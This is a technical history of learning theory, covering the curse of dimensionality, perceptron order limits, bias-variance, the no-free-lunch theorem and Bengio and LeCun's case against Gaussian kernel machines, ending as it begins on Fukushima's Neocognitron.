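Stone's 1982 paper *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression* proved that methods more sophisticated than averaging can't escape the curse of dimensionality either, at least if smoothness is all that anyone knows about the function. For functions of d inputs that are p times differentiable, no method can guarantee a squared error that shrinks faster than n^(−2p/(2p+d)) as the number of examples n grows. With p = 2, this is exactly the rate of local averaging. Extra smoothness helps. By this measure,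 a function of ten inputs with 20 derivatives is as easy to learn as a function of one input with two. In general, a function of d inputs needs 2d derivatives to match that rate, so a function of a small colour photograph would need about 300,000. A function that labels photographs "cat" or "dog" doesn't have even one derivative at the boundary where the label changes.

There are two ways to avoid Stone's limit. It applies to the hardest functions in the class, so a method that exploits some further regularity can beat it on functions that have that regularity. The inputs may also lie on a manifold with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Bengio and colleagues point out that the manifold's dimension is then the one that matters, because a nearest-neighbour program uses only short distances, over which a smooth manifold is almost flat.

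For the six-dimensional manifold of a flat shape that shifts, stretches, rotates and slants, the formula gives 10,000 examples instead of an astronomical number. But it gives four billion for 20 dimensions, and handwriting varies in many more than six ways. The neighbours must also be close enough for the manifold to look flat between them, which is difficult for a sliding letter because its path turns by nearly a right angle with each pixel it moves.

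### When every neighbour is about equally far away

By the 1990s, database researchers were searching for similar images by turning each image into a list of numbers and looking up the nearest stored list. In 1999 Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, in *When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?*, asked how much nearer that list is than the others.

The distance between two points combines one contribution from each dimension, and a sum of many independent contributions varies little relative to its size. If each coordinate is a random number between 0 and 1, two points in 100 dimensions are on average about 4.1 apart, with a standard deviation of 0.24. In 10,000 dimensions they are on average about 41 apart, and the standard deviation is still 0.24.

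Beyer and colleagues proved a general version. Let D be the distance from a new point to a random stored point. Suppose the number of stored points stays fixed as dimensions are added. If the variance of D, or of any fixed power of D, shrinks to zero relative to the square of that quantity's mean, then the ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest one approaches 1. The coordinates don't have to be independent. In one example that meets the condition, every coordinate is correlated with all the others.

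The theorem doesn't give the number of dimensions at which this starts to matter, so they ran simulations with a million stored points. In one dimension, the farthest point was about ten million times as far away as the nearest. In ten dimensions, that ratio was six orders of magnitude smaller, and by 20 dimensions the farthest point was only four times as far away. The correlated data behaved almost the same way. In a third data set, the points had up to 100 coordinates but all lay on a two-dimensional plane, and the ratio stayed as large as in ordinary two-dimensional data.

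Low intrinsic dimension is therefore an exception to the rule. Tight clusters are another, if the new point lands inside one. If it lands between clusters, choosing the nearest cluster has the same problem as choosing the nearest point. The researchers also ran searches on 13,500 real images, each summarised by its colours in 64 numbers. In 15 per cent of the searches, at least half of the collection lay within three times the distance to the best match.

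When neighbours are almost equally far away, small disturbances such as noise or a slight shift can change which one is nearest. The label may still be right, because a neighbour that is only slightly closer can belong to the right class. Distances between photographs concentrate less than distances between random points, because the pixels in a photograph are strongly related. How much less depends on the manifold. Pixel distance also has a separate fault, which is that it can put a U farther from a shifted copy of itself than from an O.

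### Perceptrons

The best-known learning machine of the period avoided storing examples at all. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron in 1958. It has a set of detectors, each of which depends on some of the pixels and outputs 0 or 1. The perceptron compares a weighted sum of these outputs with a threshold θ:

ψ(X) = 1 if α₁φ₁(X) + α₂φ₂(X) + … + αₙφₙ(X) > θ, and 0 otherwise.

Here X is the picture, each φ is a detector and each α is the weight of a detector. The designer fixes the detectors, often at random, and training changes only the weights and the threshold. The procedure raises the weights of the detectors that output 1 after a wrong "no" and lowers them after a wrong "yes". Mathematicians proved that this finds a correct set of weights whenever one exists.

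Minsky and Papert (1967), in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, remarked that the large literature on perceptrons did not explain when a perceptron can recognise a given pattern. To address this, they defined the order of a pattern as the smallest k for which some perceptron recognises it using detectors that each depend on at most k pixels.

Some patterns that seem to depend on the whole picture have a low order. "More than 50 black pixels" has order 1, because each detector can depend on a single pixel. "Exactly M black pixels" has order 2. Give each black pixel a weight of 2M − 1 and each pair of black pixels a weight of −2. With s black pixels, the total is (2M − 1)s − s(s − 1), which equals M² − (s − M)², so it reaches M² only when s = M. Convexity, or having no dents, has order at most 3, because it is enough to check that the midpoint of every pair of black points is also black.

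Parity is the opposite extreme. It asks whether the number of black pixels is even, so changing any one pixel always changes the answer. Minsky and Papert proved that its order equals the number of pixels in the picture. The proof goes like this:

1. Any detector can be rewritten as a weighted sum of "masks", which output 1 when every pixel in some set is black. A rewritten detector involves no more pixels than before.
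2. Rearranging the pixels doesn't change parity. So if one set of weights works, the average over all rearrangements works too, and after averaging, all masks of the same size have the same weight.
3. A picture with s black pixels contains s(s − 1)/2 fully black pairs, s(s − 1)(s − 2)/6 triples, and so on. The perceptron's total is therefore a polynomial in s, whose degree is at most the size K of the largest mask.
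4. This polynomial must cross the threshold every time s goes up by one, which is once for each pixel in the picture. A polynomial of degree K can cross a fixed level at most K times, so K can't be smaller than the number of pixels.

At least one detector must therefore depend on the entire picture. The weights on the masks must also grow at least exponentially with mask size, and for a 20 by 20 picture the largest would have more than a hundred digits. Parity later became a standard test for other learners, and Bengio and colleagues proved a similar limit for machines built from Gaussian similarities.

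Connectedness is closer to ordinary vision than parity is. A figure is connected if you can get from any black square to any other by stepping through black squares that share an edge. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) showed in a few lines why detectors confined to small regions can't determine whether a figure is connected. Their argument uses three long horizontal bars, one above another. At each end, a short stroke joins the middle bar to either the top bar or the bottom one.

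| Left stroke goes to | Right stroke goes to | Connected? | Total must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Top | No, the bottom bar is loose | at or below θ |
| Bottom | Top | Yes | above θ |
| Top | Bottom | Yes | above θ |
| Bottom | Bottom | No, the top bar is loose | at or below θ |

If the bars are long enough, no detector covers both ends, so moving one stroke down adds a fixed amount to the total wherever the other stroke is. Either move alone is enough to lift the total over the threshold. Moving both strokes adds both amounts, so the total in the last row is higher still, and the perceptron accepts a disconnected figure.

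This argument does not cover detectors scattered over the picture, but a longer one does, and it shows that the order of connectedness grows without limit as the picture gets bigger. According to Minsky and Papert, some detectors on a 100 by 100 grid must depend on many hundreds of points.

Minsky and Papert's main result in *Perceptrons* was that the detectors that solve a small version of parity or connectedness don't work on a larger one. Lehigh University's exhibition page, *Perceptrons; an Introduction to Computational Geometry*, repeats the usual account, in which the book identified the perceptron's trouble with the "exclusive or" function and made neural networks unpopular for a time. But exclusive or is just parity for two pixels, and a single detector that covers both pixels can compute it. Minsky and Papert also wrote that by 1969 hundreds of experiments with perceptrons had generally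 been disappointing, because perceptrons did well on very simple problems but got worse rapidly on harder ones.

The theorems apply to machines with one layer of adjustable weights on top of limited detectors. The 1967 paper already noted that a perceptron whose detectors are themselves perceptrons can solve parity. For four pixels, four intermediate units output 1 when at least one, two, three and four pixels are black, respectively, and their weights are +1, −1, +1 and −1. Their weighted sum is 1 for an odd count and 0 for an even one. Connectedness still seemed to need an exponential number of units in this design, and no one at the time had a good way to train the intermediate layer.

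A program that traces outlines one step at a time can easily check connectedness. It needs little more working memory, in bits, than twice the base-2 logarithm of the number of pixels, or about 40 bits for a million-pixel picture. The perceptron had no way to use the result of one step to decide where to look next.

Minsky and Papert thought machines could learn. They praised a checkers program that adjusted the weights of well-chosen features, and they argued that "significant learning at a significant rate presupposes some significant prior structure".

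### Bias and variance

By the end of the 1980s, researchers could train networks with a layer of adjustable units, called hidden units, between input and output, and they again hoped that a network could learn perception from raw data. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992) argued on statistical grounds in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* that networks would not learn perception this way.

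Suppose someone trains the same learner many times, each time on a fresh set of n examples. Write f(x; D) for its answer at x after training on the set D, f̄(x) for the average of those answers, and g(x) for the best possible answer. Then

average of (f(x; D) − g(x))² = (f̄(x) − g(x))² + average of (f(x; D) − f̄(x))².

The first term on the right is the squared bias, which measures how far off the learner is on average. The second is the variance, which measures how much its answer varies with the training examples. If the right answer is 10 and a rigid learner gives 6, 7 and 8 after three training sets, its squared bias is 9 and its variance is 0.67. A flexible learner that gives 4, 10 and 16 has no bias but a variance of 24, so its average squared error is larger. In the formula for local averaging, C₁/(nσ^d) is the variance and C₂σ⁴ is the squared bias.

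Geman and colleagues measured both parts on 1,200 handwritten digits from 12 people, each reduced to 16 by 16 black or white pixels. The 12 people had copied a template for each digit, which made the task too easy, so the researchers flipped each pixel with a probability of 20 per cent. They trained each method on 200 digits at a time and tested it on 600 others, using 100 different training sets for the simpler methods and usually 50 for the networks.

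In nearest-neighbour matching, averaging over more neighbours raised the bias and lowered the variance. In networks, adding hidden units or training longer mostly lowered the bias and raised the variance. A network with four hidden units did best on the test digits after about 100 rounds of training, then got worse on them while still improving on the training digits. Even the best network got roughly 40 per cent of the noisy digits wrong.

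The researchers then returned to the clean digits and changed the distance measure. Instead of counting differing pixels, the new measure counted how much one digit had to be bent to match the other, and it ignored shifts in position. Nearest-neighbour matching had performed almost identically to the trained network under the old measure, but it did clearly better than the network under the new one. The learning method was the same, and the improvement came from people building into the measure the fact that moving a digit doesn't change which digit it is.

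Knowledge of this kind is a bias in the technical sense, and it does harm if it is wrong for the task. For example, a measure that ignored rotation as well as shifts would confuse 6 and 9. No realistic training set could cover the possible images, so a learner would nearly always have to extrapolate, and flexible learners do so more or less arbitrarily. Geman and colleagues concluded that for hard perceptual problems "designing the right biases amounts to solving the problem", and that this was harder than anything to do with learning itself.

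They contrasted perception with tasks where flexible methods did work. A lender with records of many thousands of loans and about 20 facts on each applicant can estimate who will repay. At General Motors, a flexible method cut the scrap rate of engine castings by more than 75 per cent using only 470 examples with 80 variables each. However, it only had to find one range of settings that worked, not predict the outcome for every setting.

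Some of the argument has not held up. Geman and colleagues saw no reason to expect hidden units to do much better than any other flexible device, and they thought object recognition in real scenes would need too many examples to learn. Networks with many layers later learned to do it. The trade-off is also less regular than their account suggests. Their largest network, with 24 hidden units, had a lower variance than the trend predicted, and later in the 1990s other experimenters found that some networks with far more weights than training examples generalised better than small ones.

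Their point about bias has held up better. They cited cases where restricting a network's connections improved its performance, including an early convolutional network that read ZIP codes.

### No free lunch

In 1996 David Wolpert stated the need for bias in its most general form, now known as the no-free-lunch theorem. Averaged over all possible target functions, every learner makes the same number of errors on inputs outside its training set.

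A picture with two black-or-white pixels shows why. There are four possible pictures and 16 functions that label each one "yes" or "no". Suppose a learner has the correct labels of three pictures. Two of the 16 functions agree with those labels, but they disagree about the fourth picture, so any prediction is right for one and wrong for the other. With more pixels there are more functions, but those that agree with the known labels still split evenly on each unseen picture. Averaged over all these functions, a sensible prediction rule is no more accurate on unseen pictures than its opposite.

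The average gives equal weight to every function, and almost all functions are patternless. Ten black-or-white pixels can form 1,024 pictures, and there are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to give each picture one of two labels. Programs shorter than 100 bits can produce fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ of these labellings, a vanishingly small share. Most of the rest are as irregular as coin tosses, so no learner could generalize from examples of them.

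The theorem averages over all possible worlds, but the real world has regularities, such as the fact that a cat is still a cat when it shifts within an image. Bengio and LeCun therefore read the theorem as a reason to look for the right assumptions. They say the functions an intelligent system has to learn are a tiny subset of all functions, and they expect this subset to be fairly simple to describe, because the brain that learns them exists in the same physical world it has to model.

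Their example, which goes back to LeCun and Denker in 1992, is the wiring from the eye to the brain. They argue that if every arrangement of the optic nerve's fibres were equally likely, the genome could not hold a list of the correct connections. Taken literally, that looks wrong, because a list for a million fibres needs about 20 million binary digits and the human genome has room for some six billion. But development doesn't need the list, because nearly all the wiring follows a short rule: fibres that start next to each other end next to each other. Chemical gradients are enough to produce this pattern.

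Bengio and LeCun distinguish strong priors, which suit one task, from broad priors, which suit many. Smoothness, a broad prior, was the main assumption behind the kernel machines that many researchers favoured at the end of the 1990s. Kernel machines compute a weighted sum of the similarities between a new input and stored training examples.

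## Why local learners need an example for every variation, 2005 to 2007

For about ten years from the mid-1990s, many researchers preferred kernel machines, and neural networks went out of fashion. In 2000, the organisers of NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, pointed out that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted. Papers about support vector machines, the best-known type of kernel machine, were more likely to be accepted. Simard, Steinkraus and Platt reported this in 2003 in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*.

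Kernel machines were easier to train than networks with many layers. The error of such a network has many low points as its weights vary, and training can stop at a poor one. The error of a support vector machine is convex, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest level, so training reliably finds the best weights. Theorists had also proved limits on the error of kernel machines that did not depend on the number of input dimensions, so some researchers hoped these machines had escaped the curse of dimensionality.

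Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux (2005) argued in *The Curse of Dimensionality for Local Kernel Machines* that learning algorithms based on local kernels still suffer from the curse of dimensionality. In 2007, Bengio and LeCun broadened the argument and applied it to vision.

### Templates and weights

A kernel machine computes

f(x) = b + α₁K(x, x₁) + α₂K(x, x₂) + … + αₙK(x, xₙ)

and answers "yes" if f(x) is positive. Here x₁ to xₙ are the training examples, K is the kernel, which measures how similar two inputs are, and training sets the weights α and the constant b. A support vector machine gives many examples a weight of zero and can then forget them. The most common non-linear choice was the Gaussian kernel,

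K(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖²/σ²),

where ‖u − v‖ is the straight-line distance between the inputs and σ is the width. The similarity is 1 for identical inputs, 0.37 at a distance of σ, 0.018 at 2σ and 0.0001 at 3σ. Each example therefore adds a bump or a dent to f around itself and has almost no effect farther away. For this reason Bengio and LeCun described machines with such kernels as "little more than template matchers".

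Linear and polynomial kernels are not local. A linear kernel gives a single flat boundary. Polynomial kernels tend to produce extreme values away from the training examples, so most practitioners used linear or local kernels.

### Two crossings for each Gaussian

How many times can f change sign along a line? A single Gaussian with a negative constant gives two changes, one on each side of the bump. Schmitt (2002), in *Descartes' Rule of Signs for Radial Basis Function Neural Networks*, proved the general version that Bengio and colleagues relied on: with k Gaussians of the same width, f has at most 2k zeros. A short proof goes like this, with t as the position along the line and tᵢ as the centre of each Gaussian:

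1. The slope of f is a sum of k terms, each of them (t − tᵢ) times a Gaussian, apart from constant factors. The constant b drops out.
2. Multiply the slope by exp(t²/σ²), which is never zero, so the zeros stay where they are. Each term becomes (t − tᵢ) times a plain exponential, exp(2tᵢt/σ²).
3. Multiply by another exponential that cancels the one in the first term. That term is now a straight-line function, and differentiating twice removes it. A smooth function's derivative has a zero between any two of the function's own zeros, so each differentiation loses at most one zero.
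4. Repeat until one term is left. This takes 2(k − 1) differentiations, and the last term has at most one zero, so the slope has at most 2k − 1.
5. By the same rule, f has at most one more zero than its slope, which makes 2k.

*On Mixtures of Three Homoscedastic Gaussian Densities* (2026) applies this counting method to three Gaussians and finds at most five points where the slope is zero. Without the constant b, a weighted sum of k Gaussians of equal width has at most k − 1 zeros, according to *On the Limitations of First-Order Approximation in GAN Dynamics* (2017).

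The result carries over to any number of dimensions. By Pythagoras, the squared distance between an example and a point on a straight line through the input space is the squared distance from the point to the example's projection onto the line, plus the squared distance from the example to the line. The second part is the same for every point on the line, so it only rescales the example's weight. Along the line, the machine is therefore a one-dimensional machine with no more Gaussians than before.

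So if a straight line crosses the boundary between "yes" and "no" m times, the machine needs at least m/2 Gaussians, and therefore as many training examples. Bengio and colleagues draw a wavy boundary that a line crosses 19 times, which takes at least 10 Gaussians. The sine function that flips 95 times between 0 and 300 takes at least 48. That is half what a nearest-neighbour program needs, but the minimum still grows in proportion to the number of flips.

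The theorem covers only straight lines, so it does not apply directly to the winding path of a sliding W. It also does not depend on the number of input dimensions, because a line is one-dimensional in any space.

### Parity needs half of all possible inputs

Bengio and colleagues used parity, the test of whether the number of 1s in the input is even or odd, to connect variation with dimension. Parity is hard for a perceptron. The 2ᵈ possible inputs with d bits are the corners of a d-dimensional cube. A straight line passes through at most two corners, so counting crossings along a line does not help. They proved that a machine with Gaussians of one width, centred on corners, needs at least 2^(d−1) Gaussians to get every corner right, which is 524,288 for 20 bits.

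The proof starts with one bit and no constant b. The two corners are 0 and 1, with weights α₀ and α₁. Each Gaussian equals 1 at its own corner and γ = exp(−1/σ²), a number between 0 and 1, at the other. Zero black pixels is an even number and one is odd, so the machine must satisfy

α₀ + γα₁ > 0 and γα₀ + α₁ < 0.

Both conditions hold only if α₀ is positive and α₁ is negative. In particular, neither can be zero.

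When a bit is added, each corner whose last bit is 0 can be paired with the corner that differs from it only in that bit. On the half of the cube where the last bit is 0, a Gaussian centered on the other half has exactly γ times the value of its partner. Each pair therefore acts there as one Gaussian with weight α₀ + γα₁, and the machine is solving parity with one bit fewer. By the previous step, this combined weight must be positive if the corner whose last bit is 0 is even, and negative if it is odd. On the other half, the combined weight is γα₀ + α₁ and the signs are reversed. These are the same two inequalities as before, or both flipped, so again neither weight can be zero. Repeating this for every added bit shows that all 2ᵈ corners need a Gaussian.

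Adding a constant b reduces the number of Gaussians needed by at most half. By symmetry, equal Gaussians on every corner add up to the same total at each corner, so at the corners b has the same effect as adding some weight β to every Gaussian. If an even corner and an odd corner both had no Gaussian of their own, β would have to be positive for one and negative for the other. The corners without Gaussians must therefore all have the same parity, so at least 2^(d−1) Gaussians are needed. That number is enough, with a negative constant and a positive Gaussian on every even corner.

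A machine that solves parity in this way must have seen half of all possible inputs, so it has learned almost nothing beyond its examples. In one trial in the 2005 report, Bengio and colleagues trained a support vector machine on 4,000 of the 32,768 patterns of 15 bits, and it got 90 per cent of new patterns wrong. Most test patterns had a training pattern one bit away, and therefore of opposite parity, so copying the nearest example almost always gave the wrong answer. Reversing the machine's answers would have worked here, but only because the examples were so dense. In all their parity trials, the error on new patterns was 50 per cent or more.

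### Spreading labels over a graph

Photographs are cheap and labels are expensive, so in the early 2000s researchers looked for ways to use unlabelled examples as well. One popular method links every example to its near neighbours in a graph and lets the few known labels spread along the links. It chooses a number ŷ for each example, positive for one class and negative for the other, to minimise

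Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)² + (μ/2) Σ Wᵢⱼ(ŷᵢ − ŷⱼ)² + με Σ ŷᵢ².

The first sum runs over the labelled examples and keeps ŷ close to the known label y. The second pulls the ŷ values of linked examples together, with W as the strength of each link, and the third keeps the ŷ values small. The constants μ and ε set the balance between the three sums.

A region is a connected group of examples with the same predicted class. Bengio and colleagues proved that there can't be more regions than labelled examples. If a positive region had no labelled example in it, setting all its ŷ to zero would leave the first sum unchanged. It would also remove disagreement inside the region, reduce disagreement with the negative examples around it, and shrink the third sum. The total cost would be lower, so the original values could not have been the minimum.

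For the sine function, this means 96 labels, one for each stretch, even with a million unlabelled points. The method works well when all the pictures of one class form a single chain of near neighbours, because one label is then enough for the whole chain. But it can't find a region that contains no labelled example. The result is proved only for graphs in which each example is linked to a few neighbours. If every example is linked to every other, as with an untrimmed Gaussian kernel, there can be at most two regions, so the result holds trivially. Bengio and colleagues conjectured that a similar result holds for these graphs.

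### The width of the kernel

The width σ is the main thing a user of a Gaussian kernel machine has to choose. If σ is four times the largest distance between any two examples, every similarity lies between 0.94 and 1. In that range the Gaussian is close to

K(x, xᵢ) ≈ 1 − ‖x − xᵢ‖²/σ²

and ‖x − xᵢ‖² = ‖x‖² − 2x·xᵢ + ‖xᵢ‖². The only curved part is ‖x‖², and its total coefficient is proportional to the sum of the weights α. In most support vector machines that sum is zero, so what remains is a flat cut. If the sum is not zero, the boundary is part of a sphere.

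Very small widths cause the opposite problem. Suppose the nearest example is 3σ away and the next one is 4σ away. Their similarities are exp(−9) and exp(−16), so the nearest counts about 1,100 times as much. The machine copies the nearest example unless the constant b outweighs both, in which case it gives the same answer everywhere far from the data. Bengio and colleagues point out that in many dimensions, a new input will often be far from even its nearest example.

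Between the two extremes, the machine can bend its boundary, but nearby examples control how. The boundary at a point x is perpendicular to the slope of f, which is

(2/σ²) Σ αᵢ(xᵢ − x)K(x, xᵢ).

Each example adds a term to the slope that points towards or away from that example, with a size proportional to z·exp(−z²), where z is the example's distance in units of σ. This size peaks at 0.43 when z is about 0.7 and falls to 0.04 at z = 2. So the direction of the boundary is a combination of the directions to the few examples within about 2σ. If there are 5 of those and the inputs vary in 100 independent ways, the examples give the machine no information about the other 95 directions. A larger σ would bring in more examples but flatten the boundary.

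### Covering a manifold with patches

Within a patch much smaller than σ, the boundary is nearly flat. If a region has radius R and intrinsic dimension d, covering it with patches of radius r takes on the order of (R/r)ᵈ patches. Each patch needs at least a few examples of its own. With R/r = 3, the count is 729 for six dimensions, 3.5 billion for 20 and about 5 × 10⁴⁷ for 100.

The size of r depends on how sharply the manifold bends. The path of a sliding letter bends so sharply that a flat patch covers a shift of only about one pixel. A letter that can shift by up to ten pixels in each direction has 21 × 21 = 441 positions, so it needs about 441 patches. Allowing ten sizes and ten angles raises that to 44,100 for one letter in one person's handwriting. Blurring the pictures first makes the path bend more gently but removes fine detail.

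The 2005 report presents the covering argument as a conjecture with supporting reasons. The argument's exponential growth assumes that the boundary bends in all d directions. If the boundary is nearly flat across the whole region, one large patch is enough, however many dimensions there are. The argument therefore applies to perception only to the extent that the categories of images and sounds are tangled together. The faces that DiCarlo and Cox rendered suggest that these categories are tangled.

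### Finding a small mark in a large picture

Bengio and LeCun also gave an example in which a kernel machine and a machine with small detectors both get the right answer, but the kernel machine needs far more computation. The task is to find a motif of S = 5 × 5 = 25 pixels somewhere on a white picture of N = 1,000,000 pixels. The kernel machine stores a whole picture as a template for each of the D positions the motif can take, and it compares all N pixels with each template. The machine with small detectors looks at only 25 pixels at each position.

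If the task is to recognise a pattern made of two motifs that move independently, the kernel machine needs a template for every pair of positions, or D² templates. The other machine needs only a second set of detectors. In a picture 1,000 pixels wide and tall, a 5 by 5 motif can take 996 × 996 positions, so D is about a million too:

| Task | Whole-picture templates | Small detectors |
|---|---|---|
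| One motif | N × D = 10¹² operations | S × D = 25 million |
| Two motifs | N × D² = 10¹⁸ operations | 2 × S × D = 50 million |

On a computer that does a trillion operations a second, the two-motif templates take more than 11 days per picture, while the detectors take 50 millionths of a second. In a kernel machine the templates are training examples, so the two-motif machine also needs a trillion labelled pictures.

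Background clutter makes comparing whole pictures even less useful. If the background is random black and white dots, two pictures differ in about 500,000 pixels by chance, and that number typically varies by about 500 from one pair to the next. The motif accounts for at most 25 of the differing pixels. The distance between whole pictures therefore carries almost no information about the motif, while the dots elsewhere don't affect a detector that reads only its own 25 pixels.

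A small detector is local in the picture because it reads neighbouring pixels. But it gives the same response to a huge range of pictures that are far apart in the input space, so it is not local in the sense that hurts a Gaussian kernel. The detectors do have an advantage in this example, because their design already assumes that the motif is small. Someone has to build in that assumption, or a learner has to find it.

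### Varied functions with short descriptions

Bengio and his co-authors argued in both 2005 and 2007 that, despite these results, highly varying functions can be learned without detailed knowledge of the task. Parity, like the sine function, takes only a line or two of C, so a learner that favored short programs could find it from few examples. Parity's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it, stays almost the same when the input grows from 20 bits to 100, while the number of Gaussians needed rises from 524,288 to about 6 × 10²⁹.

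Counting programs shows why a preference for short ones saves examples. Suppose a program for parity takes 200 bits to write down. There are fewer than 2²⁰¹ programs of at most that length. A program that is wrong on more than 1 per cent of inputs agrees with n random examples with a probability below 0.99ⁿ. For n = 15,000, multiplying that probability by the number of programs shows that the chance of any such inaccurate program fitting all the examples is less than about one in 90,000. So a learner that picks any program of at most 200 bits consistent with 15,000 examples will almost certainly be right on at least 99 per cent of inputs, whether the inputs have 20 bits or 100.

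The count covers only examples, not computing time. Nobody can test 2²⁰¹ programs one by one, and Bengio and LeCun did not propose to. Researchers later studied the separate question of whether any practical training method can find functions like parity from examples. Bengio and LeCun used the case to show that smoothness is not special among broad priors. They favoured the broad prior that useful functions are built up in levels, with simple concepts combined into more abstract ones, which suggests learning with many layers.

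### Where the theorems stop

Schmitt proved the line theorem for Gaussians of a single width, but the same limit on sign changes holds when the widths differ. *Solving the Ho–Nguyen Conjecture for Gaussian Mixtures* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) uses the fact that a weighted sum of L Gaussians of any widths changes sign at most 2(L − 1) times along a line. A constant behaves like one extremely wide Gaussian, so k Gaussians plus a constant can change sign at most 2k times. The parity proof does need a single width, because it relies on every Gaussian shrinking by the same factor γ from one half of the cube to the other.

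The lower bound also requires the Gaussians to be centred on the corners. Bengio and colleagues showed that d + 1 Gaussians can solve parity if they can be placed anywhere. The Gaussians are spaced equally along the diagonal from the all-white corner to the all-black one, with alternating signs. For any corner, the closest point on the diagonal is one of these centres, and which one depends only on how many of the corner's bits are 1. By Pythagoras, the machine's value at the corner is a positive multiple of its value at that centre, so it has the right sign. For 20 bits this takes 21 Gaussians instead of 524,288.

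The centres on the diagonal are pictures in which every pixel is the same shade of grey, and only the all-white and all-black ones can occur as inputs. An ordinary kernel machine could not use the others, because its centres are training examples. A machine that learned where to put its centres could use them, but its error would no longer be convex, and convexity was much of the reason for using kernel machines. The solution is also fragile, because with σ = 0.25 the output for a picture with ten black pixels out of 20 is smaller than 10⁻³⁴, so a tiny disturbance could change the answer.

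The most practical objection is that a learner does not have to be perfect. A machine needs ten Gaussians to reproduce the boundary with 19 crossings exactly, but two can draw a straight line through the middle of it, which is good enough if most inputs lie far from the crossings. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this, and also note that they have no formula for how a kernel machine's error grows with dimension, like the one for local averaging. The parity theorem requires every corner to be right and gives no minimum size for a machine that gets 90 per cent right. The theorems show that certain exact solutions are very large, but experiments are needed to find out whether images and speech require anything close to them. Bengio and LeCun ran some on handwritten digits and photographs of toys.

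The most direct way to avoid needing so many examples is to change the kernel. For parity, the kernel can use the difference between two pictures' numbers of black pixels instead of the distance between the pictures. Then 21 examples are enough for 20 bits, one for each possible count. But choosing that kernel requires knowing that only the count matters, which is most of the answer. Bengio and LeCun argued that vision has the same problem. Researchers had spent nearly 50 years looking for a good similarity measure for something as basic as handwritten digits, and even a good one might be useless for other tasks. Bengio and LeCun called designing a new measure for each task "defeatism", although they admitted that it often gave quick results.

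### What kernel researchers replied

A common defence of Gaussian kernel machines, which Bengio and LeCun called "denial", was that they can approximate any function. Kůrková and Kainen (2014), in *Comparing fixed and variable-width Gaussian networks*, proved that this holds in any number of dimensions, even if all the Gaussians share one fixed width. But the proof puts no limit on how many Gaussians are needed, and the 2005 argument was about that number.

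A stronger reply is that the data's intrinsic dimension can matter more than the number of inputs. *Adaptive Learning Rates for Support Vector Machines Working on Data* (2020) shows that ordinary Gaussian support vector machines adapt to this dimension and to the smoothness of the target function. Their settings only have to be chosen in the usual way, by checking performance on held-out examples. A million pixels are therefore not an obstacle in themselves, as Bengio and colleagues had already accepted for nearest neighbours in 2005. The remaining disagreement is over data with many intrinsic dimensions and a target that varies along them.

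*How isotropic kernels perform on simple invariants* (2020) reports mixed results for targets that depend on only a few of the input directions. When the machine predicts a number, the error falls at a rate set by the total number of dimensions, so irrelevant directions slow learning as much as relevant ones. When a support vector machine chooses between two classes, the result depends on the kernel width σ. If σ is much smaller than the gaps between examples, the machine behaves like nearest neighbours and suffers the full curse of dimensionality. If the kernel is wide and the class depends on one direction, the error falls at a reasonable rate in any number of dimensions. This fits the line theorem, since a boundary with few crossings needs few Gaussians.

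The reply that took the criticism most seriously came in 2009 from Cho and Saul, in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning*. They started from a known link between the two camps: a network with one hidden layer turns into a kernel machine as the number of hidden units grows without limit. If the hidden units replace negative numbers with zero, the kernel is

K(x, y) = (1/π)‖x‖‖y‖(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ),

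where θ is the angle between the two inputs. This kernel does not fade to zero with distance, so it is not local in the Gaussian sense, and it has no width to choose. Applying it repeatedly imitates a network with several layers.

Cho and Saul tested support vector machines with kernels of this family on two tasks that other researchers had designed to show the advantage of depth. One was to decide whether a rectangle was wider than it was tall, and the other was to decide whether a white region was convex. The pictures were 28 by 28 pixels, with 12,000 training examples for the rectangles, 8,000 for the convex shapes and 50,000 test pictures for each task. The deep belief net in the table is a network with several layers, each first trained without labels.

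| Test error | Gaussian kernel | Deep belief net | Cho and Saul's kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 24.04% | 22.50% | 22.36–25.64% |
| Convex shapes | 19.13% | 18.63% | 17.15–20.51% |

The ranges cover 18 kernels, so the best one will look good partly by luck. On the rectangles, the best kernel beat the deep belief net by 0.14 percentage points, which could be chance with 50,000 pictures. Its lead of about 1.5 points on the convex shapes is too large to be chance. Kernels with several levels often did better than kernels with one, and the worst did worse than the Gaussian kernel.

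So a kernel machine could compete with a deep network on tasks chosen to suit deep networks, by giving up the Gaussian kernel. This doesn't contradict the 2005 theorems, which concern local kernels, but it weakens the broader claim that kernel machines in general were the wrong tool. A later review, *Representation Learning* (2012), repeats the case against relying on smoothness in the raw input but accepts that kernel machines still work well on top of a learned representation. It points out that learning a representation and then applying a kernel to it is the same as learning the kernel.

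## Learned layers against template matching, 1980 to 2012

The theorems about Gaussian kernel machines gave no estimate of how many errors these machines would make on real pictures or speech. Measuring that required another kind of system for comparison. One had existed since 1980, a network that applies small detectors at every position of a picture and learns what they should detect. From the late 1990s to 2012, researchers tested networks like this, and deep networks in general, against template matchers and then against the best hand-designed features.

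### From the Neocognitron to LeNet

In *Neocognitron*, Fukushima (1980) described a network modelled on the visual cortex of cats. The physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found "simple" cells there that respond to an edge at one place and angle, and "complex" cells that respond to the same edge anywhere in a small area. Fukushima's network alternates layers of S-cells, modelled on the simple cells, with layers of C-cells, modelled on the complex cells. An S-cell responds to one feature in a 5 by 5 patch of the layer below. A C-cell responds when any S-cell in a small group does, so it stays active if the feature moves slightly.

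The S-cells are arranged in planes. The cells in a plane have the same incoming connections but at different positions, so each plane detects one feature everywhere in the picture. For a capital A, one plane might respond to the peak and two others to the places where the crossbar meets the sides. A cell in the next S-layer responds when these features appear in roughly the right arrangement. Each part can be slightly out of place on its own, and the tolerance grows from layer to layer, whereas a template of the whole letter requires every part to line up.

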